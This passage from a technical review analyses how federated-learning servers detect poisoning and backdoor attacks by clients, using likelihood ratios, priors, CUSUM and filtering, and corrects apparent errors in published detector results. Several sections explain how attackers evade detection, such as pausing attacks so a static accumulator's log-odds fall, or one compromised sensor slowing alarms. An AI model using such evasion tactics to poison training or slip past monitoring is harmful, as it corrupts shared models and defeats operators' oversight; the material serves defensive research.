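A detector score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability. Twarakavi and Nadendla take the global model's previous loss on server-held data, reduce it by a small tolerance, and subtract the loss of the client's new model. They pass the difference through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and use the average over recent rounds as the probability that the client is compromised. If the previous loss was 0.50 and the tolerance is 2%, a client that lowers the loss to 0.45 gets 0.51, and one that raises it to 0.90 gets 0.40. The client that lowers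 the loss receives the higher probability of compromise, so the sign in the printed formula appears to be reversed. With the sign corrected, the values would be 0.49 and 0.60. These values depend on the scale of the loss function, and the formula does not relate them to how often clients with such losses turn out to be malicious.

A theoretical bound can sometimes replace a measured false-positive rate. *FLAegis* (2025) describes a detector that sets its threshold from an upper bound on the probability that an honest client's score exceeds a given value. This bound applies only to honest clients, so computing the likelihood ratio still requires a detection rate, which depends on the attack.

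### What the usual signals need and miss

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two updates. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, compare each update with the direction that would reduce the loss on a small dataset held by the server. This should catch sign-flipping, but cosine similarity does not measure size. If the server's direction is (1, 0), an honest update of (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.8. A malicious update of (0.1, 9.9) is almost ten times as long as the honest one, but its similarity of 0.01 passes a threshold of 0. A stricter threshold would also exclude honest clients with unusual data, so Mai and colleagues recommend a loose one combined with other defences.

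Measures of an update's size or its distance from other updates need no server data. However, Raza, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, note that distance-based methods require the number of attackers to be known or to stay below some limit. Attackers can also exploit the differences between honest clients. In the MinMax attack, which Zhang and colleagues include in their benchmark, the attacker keeps the malicious update's largest distance from any honest update below the largest distance between two honest ones. This leaves the attacker more room when the honest clients' data differ more. In a mimic attack, the malicious clients all copy one honest update, so their updates look honest but give that client's data too much influence.

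The loss on server-held data shows whether an update helps. Mai and colleagues estimate how much each update would reduce the server's loss and subtract a penalty for its length. With a penalty factor of 0.1, the honest update above scores 0.7 and the malicious one −9.7. The server's data must somewhat resemble the clients' data. In one of Mai and colleagues' experiments, the server holds 900 images from a different collection that contains no frogs, so an honest client with many frog pictures could look unhelpful. Raza and colleagues add that honest models can perform badly for many reasons, such as too little data or different training settings. And a backdoor may hardly affect the loss on clean data.

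FLDetector, an earlier method, predicts each client's model from previous rounds and flags clients whose actual models repeatedly differ from the prediction. Mai and colleagues suspect that this fails against poisoned data, and a client that trains on the same false labels in every round may indeed be quite predictable. The method also needs clients that return often. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, found that FLDetector's accuracy against one attack fell from 96% to 75% when the server selected only a fifth of the clients per round.

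The rule that turns a signal into a decision can destroy evidence about the system, whatever the signal is. Mai and colleagues discard a fixed share of the updates in every round, for example the worst half. This may protect the average, but the number of rejections is the same with or without an attack, so it cannot be used to detect one.

### The SafeFL comparison

Dou and colleagues propose SafeFL, which tests clients' models on artificial data. In the first 25 rounds (30 for two of their datasets), the server groups the clients' models by similarity and averages only the largest group. It then constructs 100 artificial examples such that training on them for 15 steps moves the model from one of these early states to roughly where it was 15 rounds later. From then on, the server computes the loss of every client's model on these examples. One version, SafeFL-CL, groups the losses and flags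 every client outside the largest group. The other, SafeFL-ML, flags every client whose loss is above the median.

They compared both versions with seven earlier detectors on five image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, 100 clients trained for 1,500 rounds. All clients took part in every round, and the 30 malicious ones attacked each time. The Trim attack is designed to defeat aggregation by medians and trimmed averages. The Scaling attack plants a backdoor and enlarges the update, while the distributed backdoor attack splits the trigger among four groups of clients. In mixed attacks, half of the malicious clients use one method and half use another. In the adaptive attack, the attacker knows every honest client's model and the server's defence.

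The published error rates need correcting because the two columns seem to be swapped. Dou and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the share of honest clients flagged and the false-negative rate as the share of malicious clients missed. For FLAME, a detector that groups similar updates, they report a false-positive rate of 0.09, a false-negative rate of 0.28 and an overall accuracy of 0.78 under the Trim attack. With 70 honest and 30 malicious clients, those rates imply an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.72 = 0.85. Swapping them gives 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.91 = 0.78, which matches the reported accuracy. The other CIFAR-10 rows for the adaptive attack are also consistent only if the columns are swapped, as are the separate precision and recall figures, which treat "honest" as the positive class.

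Correcting the swap lowers the likelihood ratio for a flag from FLAME from 0.72/0.09 = 8 to 0.91/0.28 = 3.3. The paper also cites a rate of 0.45 for another detector, DeepSight, as a sign that it misclassifies many honest clients, but this rate is actually the share of malicious clients that DeepSight missed.

The next table gives corrected rates on CIFAR-10 and the ratios calculated from them. FLTrust compares clients' models with one the server trains on its own data.

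| Detector | Attack | Malicious missed | Honest flagged | Ratio for a flag | Ratio for no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLDetector | Trim | 2% | 5% | 20 | 0.02 |
| FLDetector | Scaling + distributed backdoor | 34% | 30% | 2.2 | 0.49 |
| FLDetector | Adaptive | 20% | 13% | 6.2 | 0.23 |
| FLAME | Adaptive | 34% | 18% | 3.7 | 0.41 |
| FLTrust | Adaptive | 37% | 27% | 2.3 | 0.51 |
| SafeFL-CL | Adaptive | 3% | 6% | 16 | 0.03 |

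The same detector can have a ratio of 20 or of 2.2, depending on the attack. A server operator who does not know which attack to expect therefore cannot simply use the best measured value. Under the adaptive attack, the seven earlier detectors missed between 10% and 45% of malicious clients on CIFAR-10. SafeFL-CL missed at most 3% on any of the five datasets and flagged 4% to 9% of honest clients. Dou and colleagues built this attack from an earlier general recipe, and an attack aimed at the first 25 rounds might do better.

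The published results for SafeFL-ML contradict its description. Its median rule flags 50 of 100 clients in every round. With 30 malicious clients, it must flag at least 20 honest ones, so its detection accuracy cannot exceed 80%. The published accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 89% to 95% under the six main attacks and 94% with no attacker, where the rule could reach only about 50%. The table above therefore omits SafeFL-ML, and the discrepancy is a reason for caution about the remaining results in the comparison until other researchers reproduce them.

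All these rates describe individual clients, so the server cannot insert them into the filter for the threat state. For example, FLAME flagged 43 of 100 clients when there was no attacker. Under the Trim attack it flagged about 27 malicious and 20 honest clients, 47 in total. Under the mixture of scaling and distributed backdoors it flagged all 30 malicious clients but only 11 honest ones, 41 in total, which is fewer than with no attack. During an attack, a flag from FLAME is useful evidence about which clients are malicious, but the number of flags is almost no evidence of whether an attack is under way. SafeFL-CL flagged practically nobody without an attacker and about 33 clients under the adaptive attack, so its count would make a good alarm for the whole system if these results hold up.

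### Rare attacks

When attacks are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. If 1% of rounds contain an attack, the running detector raises 70 true alarms and 990 false ones in 10,000 rounds, so a single alarm increases the probability of an attack from 1% to only 6.6%. The server in the earlier example acted at 10%, so one alarm would no longer be enough for it to act.

A single alarm would need a likelihood ratio of 99 to raise the probability of an attack from 1% to 50%. If the detector still caught 70% of attacks, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.7%. Raising the threshold could achieve that rate, but with the normal score distributions above, the detector would then catch only about 26% of attacks, and the posterior probability of an attack after an alarm would be 27%. Rates this low are also hard to confirm, because even after 300 attack-free rounds with no false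 alarms, the true rate could still be 1%.

Experiments contain so many attackers that a detector's flags are more reliable than they would be if attackers were rare. With 30% malicious clients, a client that SafeFL-CL flags under the adaptive attack has an 87% chance of being malicious. If only 1% of clients were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, the chance would be 14%.

### Repeated evidence

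The natural response to weak evidence is to collect more of it, but this works only if the errors in different rounds are independent. Suppose a detector flags malicious clients in 70% of rounds and assumes that it flags honest ones in 10%. Client 9, the honest hospital with unusual patients, is an exception: the detector flags it in 60% of rounds. In ten rounds it typically receives six flags, and a static accumulator multiplies the odds by

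$$\frac{7^6}{3^4} \approx 1{,}450 .$$

This raises the probability that client 9 is malicious from 1% to 94%. After twenty such rounds it exceeds 99.99%. The server has in effect counted the same fact twelve times, that the hospital's patients are unusual.

With client 9's true false-positive rate of 0.60, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.60 = 1.17, and a round without a flag has a ratio of 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Six flags in ten rounds would then lower the probability that the client is attacking from 1% to 0.8%. With an assumed false-positive rate of 0.10, a flag adds 1.95 to the log-odds and a round without one subtracts 1.10. The log-odds then rise on average for any client flagged in more than 36% of rounds, so a static accumulator will eventually classify every such client as an attacker.

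Published averages do not show how many such clients there are. SafeFL-CL flagged 6% of honest clients per round under the adaptive attack, about four out of 70. Accumulating evidence would clear them if they were different clients each time, but if the same four were flagged every round, a likelihood ratio of 16 per flag would raise each one's probability of being malicious from 1% to 98% in three rounds. Partly to protect honest clients, Dou and colleagues discard a flagged client's model only for the current round instead of excluding the client permanently.

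One remedy is to give each client its own baseline, estimated from how often the detector flagged it in the past. This takes time, because after ten rounds an estimated flag rate of 60% still has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. It also works poorly against attackers who start early. If a client is malicious from the first round and the detector flags it in 70% of rounds, its baseline becomes 70%, so later flags are no evidence against it. The server also has to recognise a client from one round to the next to build its baseline, which it often cannot do with phones.

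A compromise is to describe the whole population of honest clients. Suppose the operator knows from trusted clients that the detector flags 5% of honest clients in 60% of rounds and the rest in 10%. For an honest client, a particular sequence of six flags and four rounds without one has the probability

$$0.05 \times 0.6^6 \times 0.4^4 + 0.95 \times 0.1^6 \times 0.9^4 .$$

For a malicious client, the likelihood is $0.7^6 \times 0.3^4$, which is about 16 times as much. The posterior for client 9 is then 14% instead of 94%. A malicious client that attacks in five rounds out of six is also flagged in 60% of rounds, so the flags alone cannot distinguish it from client 9.

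A cruder method is to raise every likelihood ratio to a power below 1. If a typical fault lasts four rounds, for example, the power 1/4 makes four rounds count as one. Client 9's probability after ten rounds would then be about 6%. But a truly malicious client with seven flags in ten rounds would reach only 12%, compared with 99.7% at full weight. Down-weighting slows the growth of both clients' log-odds by the same factor. Client 9's log-odds still rise on average, so a static accumulator eventually classifies it as malicious anyway.

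Capping the likelihood ratio of a single round limits the extreme values that come from fitted tails or from error rates of zero. Dou and colleagues report several results in which SafeFL-CL made no errors. Taken literally, a false-positive rate of zero would make one flag infinitely strong evidence, which no later evidence could reverse. Their table rounds to two decimals, so 0.00 only means less than 0.5%, which supports a ratio of at most about 200. But a cap also limits the effect of strong evidence of a real attack. With a cap of 20, even an unmistakable one-shot backdoor could raise a 1% probability of attack to no more than 17% in the round in which it happens.

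A fault that keeps setting off the alarm also misleads the filter for the whole system, but the filter's posterior falls quickly once the fault is repaired.

### Scores that drift during training

Even correctly measured error rates can become outdated, because updates change during training. Zhang and colleagues note that honest updates vary less as the model converges. Suppose a server flags every update longer than 1.0. Early in training, honest updates have a length of 0.5, so an attacker's update ten times as long is flagged. Later, when honest updates have a length of 0.05, an attacker's update ten times as long is only 0.5 and passes. A server still using the early error rates would then count the lack of a flag as evidence that no attack is under way.

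Scores can also drift toward more false alarms. According to Mai and colleagues, the direction computed from the server's data roughly follows that of the clients while the model is far from its optimum. Near the optimum this agreement may weaken, and honest updates then start to look wrong. If both means in the example with normal distributions rise by 1 while the threshold stays at 1.28, the alarm rate increases from 10% to 39% in quiet rounds and from 70% to 94% under attack. The likelihood ratio of an alarm therefore falls from 7 to 2.4. Since 39% exceeds the critical 36%, a static accumulator that still uses the old ratios would slowly raise the probability of attack toward 1 even with no attack under way.

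*FIDELIS* (2025) illustrates the size of such changes. It tests a trained "judge" model as the detector, with 25% of clients malicious. From the sixth epoch of training, the judge catches 95% to 100% of malicious updates. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, is 70% to 75% for most of training but reaches 90% early and late. At a detection rate of 97%, an F1 score of 72.5% implies that the judge flags about 24% of honest updates, while a score of 90% implies about 6%. The likelihood ratio of a flag would vary between roughly 4 and 16 within one training run.

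The remedy is to measure the rates again at several stages. The server can take the current model, simulate honest clients with public data, add simulated attacks and count alarms. It can use the same simulations to check the calibration of the whole filter. If the filter gives a posterior of about 0.7 in 200 simulated rounds and only 60 of them contain an attack, its likelihood ratios are too strong or its prior is too high. The server also needs to measure again after the system changes. When Dou and colleagues added noise to clients' models to protect privacy, the share of honest clients that SafeFL-CL flagged when there was no attack rose from 0% to 11% at the highest noise level.

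Raza and colleagues use public data to set the threshold. They train a reference model on part of the data, then an auditor model that learns how the reference model's last hidden layer normally responds. To test a client, the server loads the client's parameters into the reference model and measures the abnormal rate, which is the percentage of test examples that produce a response the auditor classifies as abnormal. The threshold is the reference model's abnormal rate on test data plus the difference between its test and training rates. If the test rate is 6% and the training rate is 4%, the threshold is 8%.

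This avoids learning from clients who may be malicious, but the public data must represent every class and be out of the attacker's reach. Raza and colleagues admit that this assumption may look strong, but they consider such datasets common in many fields. Simulated clients may also be more alike than real ones, which would make the estimated false-alarm rate too low. The simulation also contains only attacks that the operator has thought of. Because FLDetector's ratio depends so much on the attack, it may be wise to use the lowest plausible ratio, although this would slow detection.

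If the server instead learns its rates from past rounds, some of those rounds may have been poisoned. Suppose it estimates the alarm rate in quiet rounds from a period it believes to be quiet, but 20% of the rounds contained attacks. It would get 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 70% = 22%. The likelihood ratio of an alarm would drop from 7 to 3.2, so the past attacks would make later ones harder to detect. An attacker could exploit this by gradually strengthening the attack while the server keeps adjusting.

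SafeFL has a similar weakness because its artificial data come from the first 25 rounds, when the attacker is already active. Dou and colleagues changed only the grouping algorithm the server uses in those rounds. SafeFL-CL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 then fell from 100% to 79% under the Trim attack and from 100% to 72% under the distributed backdoor. A server that trusted every client would have an accuracy of 70%.

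### How often attackers strike

The experiments provide no prior, because researchers choose how many clients are malicious. Dou and colleagues argue that malicious shares above 40% are unrealistic in deployed systems, but this is an upper limit on the share of malicious clients, not an estimate of how often attacks occur. Twarakavi and Nadendla cite a count of 16,200 AI-driven persistent attacks in 2025, more than half of them against healthcare and finance. The count is not specific to federated training and omits the number of systems or rounds at risk, so it cannot give the probability that a deployed federated system is under attack in a given round.

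An operator can divide the prior into two parts that are easier to judge, the probability that an attacker is present and the probability that a round includes a malicious client if so. *DROP* (2025) models the number of malicious clients in a random draw with a binomial distribution. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an attacker controls one in every 1,000 clients, and the server draws 100 clients per round. If the attacker is present, a draw contains at least one malicious client with probability $1-0.999^{100}$, or 9.5%. The prior for an attack in a given round is then 0.1 × 9.5%, or about 1%.

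In this case the attack rounds are scattered at random and rarely consecutive, so it makes more sense to estimate whether an attacker is present at all. The running detector raises an alarm in 0.095 × 70% + 0.905 × 10% = 15.7% of rounds when an attacker is present and in 10% otherwise, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. On average, it would take nearly 300 rounds for the evidence to raise the probability of an attacker from 10% to 90%.

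Evidence accumulates much faster when attacks last ten rounds on average, as in the earlier example. The next table shows the filter's posterior after successive alarms for five long-run priors, each of which is also the starting probability of an attack.

| Share of rounds with an attack | After one alarm | After two | After three | Alarms needed to exceed 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 5 |
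| 0.1% | 0.7% | 4.3% | 22% | 4 |
| 1% | 6.6% | 31% | 73% | 3 |
| 5% | 27% | 70% | 92% | 2 |
| 17% | 58% | 89% | 97% | 1 |

After one alarm, the posterior probability of an attack ranges from negligible to above 50%, depending on the prior. After three alarms, it is above 50% for every prior of 1% or more, but still below 50% for the two lowest priors. The choice of prior therefore matters less in a long attack, but the result depends almost entirely on it when an attack lasts only one or two rounds.

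The operator does not always need an exact prior. If the server acts above a posterior of 10%, one alarm is enough whenever the prior exceeds 1.6%, so the operator only has to judge whether attacks occur in more than about one round in 60. The operator can also spread the prior over several values, much as Muñoz-González and colleagues use a Beta distribution for each client's rate of good updates. An operator who considers 0.1% and 5% equally plausible has an overall prior of 2.55%, which one alarm raises to 15.5%. Almost all of that posterior comes from the 5% value, so it depends mainly on how much weight the operator gives to the most pessimistic value.

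## Mathematical results on attacks that start, stop or alternate

After choosing alarm rates and a prior, an operator can calculate how soon the server should detect an attack. Statisticians have studied this problem for decades as quickest change detection, mostly for a single permanent change, such as an attack that starts and never stops. An attack that stops and restarts needs different methods.

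### Two rules for an attack that never stops

Setting $d=0$ in the two-state filter gives Shiryaev's rule. In odds, the update becomes

$$O' = \Lambda\,\frac{O+a}{1-a},$$

and the server acts once the posterior reaches a fixed threshold. According to a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, this rule has the shortest mean delay of all rules that keep the probability of acting before the attack below a given limit. The result assumes that an attack is equally likely to start in every quiet round.

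The CUSUM rule (short for cumulative sum) does not need a value for $a$. The server keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratios, resets it to zero whenever it would become negative, and acts when it reaches a threshold $b$:

$$W' = \max(0,\; W+\ln\Lambda).$$

As before, an alarm adds 1.95 and a silence subtracts 1.10. The total equals the evidence for an attack that began at the most likely starting point.

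Among rules with a given mean time to a false alarm, CUSUM has the smallest mean delay in the worst case, when the attack's starting time and the evidence before it are least favourable. The review *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) credits Gary Lorden with proving this in 1971 for the limit of very rare false alarms and George Moustakides with proving it exactly in 1986. Lorden also showed that a threshold of $\ln\gamma$ guarantees a mean of at least $\gamma$ rounds to a false alarm.

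The next table applies both rules to the six rounds of the worked example, with $a=0.02$ and a starting probability of 0.05.

| Round | Evidence | Shiryaev posterior | CUSUM total | Filter with $d=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | silence | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | alarm | 0.24 | 1.95 | 0.22 |
| 3 | alarm | 0.71 | 3.89 | 0.66 |
| 4 | alarm | 0.95 | 5.84 | 0.91 |
| 5 | silence | 0.86 | 4.74 | 0.61 |
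| 6 | silence | 0.67 | 3.64 | 0.29 |

After two silences, Shiryaev's posterior is still 0.67. The rule assumes that an attack cannot end, so under this rule, silences are evidence only that the attack may never have begun. Long quiet periods do not make either rule slow to react, because the CUSUM total cannot fall below zero and Shiryaev's posterior cannot fall below about 0.01. The posterior stays above that level because an attack may start in any round.

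### Delay against false alarms

Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. For very rare false alarms, Xie and colleagues give the relation

$$\text{mean delay} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{mean rounds to a false alarm})}{D}.$$

Here $D$ is the average log-likelihood ratio in an attack round, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. No rule can beat this delay to first order. For the running detector,

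$$D = 0.7\ln 7 + 0.3\ln\tfrac13 = 1.03 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A mean of 1,000 rounds to a false alarm therefore implies a delay of $6.9/1.03$, or about 7 rounds. Making false alarms five times rarer costs only 1.6 rounds more.

Improving the detector shortens the delay much more than loosening the threshold. If the server uses the normally distributed score from the earlier example instead of a binary alarm, $D$ rises to 1.62 and the delay falls to about 4 rounds. For a backdoor that sets off the alarm in only 30% of rounds, $D$ is 0.15 and the delay is about 45 rounds.

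Even the figure of 45 rounds applies only if the operator has set the likelihoods for this backdoor. A CUSUM set for alarms in 70% of attack rounds falls on average when alarms occur in fewer than 36% of rounds, so its total would keep returning to zero during the backdoor attack. Xie and colleagues describe two remedies for an unknown attack strength. The server can compute the total for every possible strength and use the largest, or it can average the likelihoods over the strengths. With only two candidate alarm rates, such as 30% and 70%, it could run two CUSUMs at once.

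The figure of 7 rounds is a rough estimate when training lasts only 50 rounds, because the formula ignores constant terms that matter in a short run and becomes accurate only as false alarms become very rare. For Shiryaev's rule with a 5% limit on acting too early, the corresponding formula gives a delay of about 3 rounds. But after a long quiet period, the posterior takes at least four rounds to reach 0.95, even with an alarm in every round.

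The detection delay also varies widely around its mean. With the CUSUM threshold at $\ln 1000 = 6.9$ and the total at zero when the attack starts, the server detects 24% of attacks after four rounds, 67% within seven and 88% within ten. An attack that starts in round 47 of 50 will probably go undetected. When the mean time to a false alarm is twenty times the length of the run, it is clearer to give the chance of a false alarm during the run, which is about 5%.

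### One compromised source of evidence

These delays hold if the attacker can influence the evidence only by attacking. Bayraktar and Lai (2013), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, drop this assumption. In their model, at least three sensors report to a control centre, which sums their evidence and runs CUSUM on the total. The sensors' signals are independent and identically distributed, and a real change affects all of them at the same time. The attacker controls one unknown sensor and can make it report anything. A federated counterpart would be a server that asks clients for the current model's loss on their own data.

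In one simple attack, the compromised sensor reports a constant upward trend, $N$ times as strong as the trend a real change would cause at one of the $N$ sensors. Even before any change, the sum then rises as fast as it would after a real change with all sensors honest. The mean time to a false alarm normally grows exponentially with the threshold, but under this attack it grows only in proportion to the threshold, so the operator needs a far higher threshold to keep false alarms rare.

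The detection delay also grows in proportion to the threshold, so it becomes linear in the mean time to a false alarm instead of logarithmic. Bayraktar and Lai's bounds imply that the delay is at least $N/(3N-2)$ of that time, which is always more than a third. They prove the bounds for a continuous-time model in which the signals are Brownian motion, a continuous form of random walk.

One repair is to run a separate CUSUM for each sensor and act only when a second sensor raises an alarm. A single compromised sensor then can't cause a false alarm alone or prevent the others from raising two alarms. The delay is again logarithmic, whatever strategy the attacker uses and however often it changes. A second version divides the sensors into three groups, runs one CUSUM per group and acts when two groups have raised an alarm. This is faster because each group pools its evidence, but the sensors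 must send their raw signals to the control centre.

The next table gives the delays that their formulas imply for nine sensors, a signal strength of 1 and a mean time to false alarm of 1,000 units. The calculations omit the terms that vanish in the limit.

| Scheme | Mean delay in time units |
|---|---|
| One CUSUM on the sum, all sensors honest | 1.6 |
| One CUSUM on the sum, one sensor compromised | at least 360 |
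| Act on the second sensor's alarm | at most 29 |
| Act on the second of three groups' alarms | at most 9 |

Both repairs still have logarithmic delays in discrete time. If up to $m$ sensors may be compromised, and $m is less than half the number of sensors, the server can wait for the $(m+1)$th alarm. With ten malicious clients among 100, it would wait for the eleventh.

The assumption of identical signals is harder to meet in federated training. A client with unusual data may raise an alarm in a quiet period, and the attacker then needs only one more alarm. A backdoor also hardly changes the loss on honest clients' data, so those clients may have no change to report.

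### Dating an attack from the model's path

The path of the model's parameters during training is another source of evidence. *Sharp Gaussian approximations for Decentralized Federated Learning* (Bonnerjee, Karmakar and Wu, 2026) uses it to test whether an attack has begun and to estimate when. The setting is training without a central server, in which clients run stochastic gradient descent on their own data and periodically average their parameters with their neighbours'.

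Let $\bar Y_s$ be the average of the parameters over all clients and over the first $s$ steps. At step $t$, the test statistic is

$$R_t = \max_{1\le s\le t} s\,\lvert \bar Y_s-\bar Y_t\rvert ,$$

and the value of $s$ that gives the maximum is the estimated start of the attack. Suppose a parameter stays at 2.0 for ten steps and at 2.3 for the next ten. Its average is 2.0 after ten steps and 2.15 after twenty, so $s=10$ gives 10 × 0.15 = 1.5. Other values of $s$ give less, and the estimate is therefore that the change came after step 10.

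The server also needs to know how large $R_t$ becomes without an attack. This is hard to calculate, so Bonnerjee and colleagues simulate attack-free paths with

$$Y^G_t = (I-\eta_t A)\,Y^G_{t-1} + \eta_t K^{-1/2} Z_t .$$

In this formula, $\eta_t$ is the step size, $A$ describes the curvature of the loss near its minimum, $K$ is the number of clients, and $Z_t$ is normally distributed noise that imitates the randomness of the gradients. The running sums of the simulated and real paths provably stay close at all steps simultaneously. The test raises an alarm when $R_t$ exceeds the 95% quantile of the simulated values by a set margin.

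The first test used a linear regression with two coefficients. Ten clients averaged their parameters every 20 steps, and halfway through the 500 steps, the true coefficients for five of them shifted by a fixed amount.

| Shift in coefficients | Probability of an alarm | Mean estimated start | Mean step of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 4.6% | – | – |
| 0.5 | 17% | 201 | 401 |
| 1 | 97% | 265 | 412 |
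| 2 | 100% | 250 | 356 |
| 3 | 100% | 250 | 335 |

Strong attacks were easy to detect, but detecting even the strongest took 85 steps on average, or about four averaging periods. Estimates of when the attack started were accurate on average, but for a shift of 3, 95% of them lay between steps 94 and 276, so a single estimate could be far too early.

In a second experiment, five clients learned to classify handwritten digits with a linear model on heavily compressed images. At step 50 of 200, three clients began to swap labels, for example between 1 and 7. The test raised an alarm in 90% of these runs and in 6% of runs without an attack. On average, the alarm came at step 96, about nine averaging periods after the attack began, and the mean estimate of the attack's start was step 58.

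The result is a yes-or-no test with no prior. To get a posterior for the whole run, an operator can treat an alarm as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.06 = 15. If the prior probability of such an attack during the run is 10%, an alarm raises it to about 63%.

The theory assumes a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards everywhere and has a single minimum. This excludes ordinary neural networks. The digit experiment took the curvature and noise from a preliminary training phase, which would have to be free of attacks. The simulation is also less accurate when clients differ more. For a related measure of the path, the largest relative error in the simulated quantiles rose from 24% to 61% when the variance between clients' true coefficients rose from 1 to 5.

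Alternating attacks are also harder to detect with this statistic. If the parameter in the small example switches between 2.0 and 2.3 every two steps, it spends just as many steps at 2.3, but $R_t$ after twenty steps is 0.3 instead of 1.5.

### Attacks that end before the server reacts

A mean detection delay of seven rounds is of little use against an attack that lasts three rounds. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, argue that a late detection should count as a miss if the harm is already done, as it may be after a one-shot backdoor. They propose maximising the probability of detecting an attack before it ends, while limiting the probability of a false alarm in any window of a chosen length.

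The mean time to a false alarm can mislead. A rule that never acts in the first 1,000 rounds and then almost certainly acts in the next has a long mean time to a false alarm, but a false alarm is almost certain in round 1,001 if there is no attack. The limit on the probability of a false alarm in each window of rounds excludes such rules. For a rule that is equally likely to raise a false alarm in every round, a 5% limit per 50 rounds corresponds to a mean of 975 rounds.

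The appropriate rule depends on what the operator knows about the duration of attacks:

- If the operator knows nothing about it, choosing the most likely start and end leads back to CUSUM.
- If attacks last at most $M$ rounds, the same reasoning gives a CUSUM that considers only starting points within the last $M$ rounds.
- If they last exactly $M$ rounds, the server adds up the evidence from the last $M$ rounds and compares the sum with a threshold.

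With the running detector, a server could act whenever three consecutive rounds produce alarms. This rule would catch 34% of three-round attacks before they end and raise a false alarm every 1,110 rounds on average. Starting from a total of zero, the CUSUM with a threshold of 6.9 needs at least four alarms, so it would catch none of these attacks in time. Against ten-round attacks, the CUSUM would catch 88% in time and the three-alarm rule 86%.

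For an attack that lasts a single round, the best rule is the Shewhart chart, which uses only the current round's evidence. Xie and colleagues note that it maximises the probability of detecting a change in the round it occurs. With the running detector, it would catch 70% of one-round attacks but also raise a false alarm in 10% of rounds without an attack.

### Attacks that stop and return

A static accumulator performs worst against an attacker who alternates between attacking and behaving honestly. If the server starts from even odds and sees 50 rounds without an alarm, the log-odds of an attack fall to −55. If an attack then starts, the accumulator needs 29 consecutive alarms to bring the probability above 50%. A real attack also produces some rounds without an alarm, so passing 50% would take more than 50 rounds on average.

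The worked example's filter needs only two consecutive alarms to raise its posterior above 50% and four to raise it above 95%, because the posterior never falls below about 0.01. Because the filter reacts this quickly, its posterior in a quiet system also exceeds 50% by mistake about once in 100 rounds, and 95% about once in 10,000. A server should therefore take measures that are hard to undo only when the posterior passes 95%.

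With the static accumulator, an attacker who pauses often enough may never be detected. The log-odds fall on average when alarms occur in fewer than 36% of rounds, which happens when the attack is active in less than about 43% of rounds. If it is active in 40%, the log-odds fall by an average of 0.063 per round. After 300 rounds, 120 of them with an attack, the static accumulator would typically put the probability of an attack below one in 100 million.

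The static accumulator compares two hypotheses, that every round contains an attack and that none does. Neither is true when attacks start and stop, and more data only raises the probability assigned to the one that fits slightly better. The filter instead estimates the current threat state. If the attacker strikes for four rounds after a long quiet period, the posterior has a 78% chance of exceeding 50% at some point during the attack, which is the probability of at least two consecutive alarms. The posterior falls again when the attacker pauses, so a server needs the dormant state described earlier to keep track of the attacker's presence.

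### Wrong transition probabilities

The filter's advantage depends on $a$ and $d$. The first row of the next table uses the values from the worked example, and each later row changes one of them. The alarm rates stay at 70% and 10%.

| $a$ | $d$ | Alarms to pass 50% after a long silence | Silences to fall below 50% after a long series of alarms | Range of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 2 | 2 | 0.010–0.982 |
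| 0.001 | 0.10 | 4 | 2 | 0.0005–0.981 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 | 2 | 0.115–0.982 |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 2 | 6 | 0.010–0.9998 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 0.008–0.836 |

If $a$ is too low, the server reacts late to new attacks. If it is too high, a single false alarm, which occurs in one quiet round in ten, is enough to make an attack seem likely. If $d$ is too low, the posterior stays high after an attack has ended, so defensive measures stay on too long.

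Too high a value of $d$ causes the opposite error. With $d=0.50$, one missed round during an attack brings the posterior below 0.5. The posterior also cannot exceed 0.836, so a server that acts only above 0.9 would never act.

The operator needs a rough idea of how long attacks last as well as an accurate long-run prior. Per-round start and stop probabilities of 0.002 and 0.01 imply the same 17% share of attack rounds as 0.02 and 0.10, but the attacks last an average of 100 rounds instead of ten. An attacker who learns the server's settings can also change when attacks start and stop, which researchers study directly using simulations and game models with changing attackers.

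### Other ways to discount old evidence

An operator who has no basis for $a$ and $d$ may prefer a simpler method. A forgetting factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 reduces the old log-odds by a fixed proportion before adding the new evidence:

$$\ell' = \lambda\,\ell + \ln\Lambda .$$

Xie and colleagues describe a closely related rule, the exponentially weighted moving average. A sliding window instead gives full weight to the last few rounds and none to earlier ones. The next table compares these methods with the filter. All start from even odds, and the window starts from even odds again each time it is recalculated.

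| Method | Alarms to pass 50% after 50 silences | Silences to fall below 50% after 50 alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Static accumulator | 29 | 89 |
| Forgetting factor of 0.9 | 5 | 10 |
| Window of ten rounds | 4 | 7 |
| Filter with $a=0.02$, $d=0.10$ | 2 | 2 |

With two alarms and three silences, a forgetting factor of 0.7 gives an estimate close to the filter's. But it works poorly when the detector fails and provides no evidence. The log-odds then shrink towards zero, so the estimated probability of an attack approaches 50%, whereas the filter's estimate would approach the long-run prior of 17%. The operator can correct this by shrinking the log-odds towards those of the prior, which again requires an estimate of how common attacks are.

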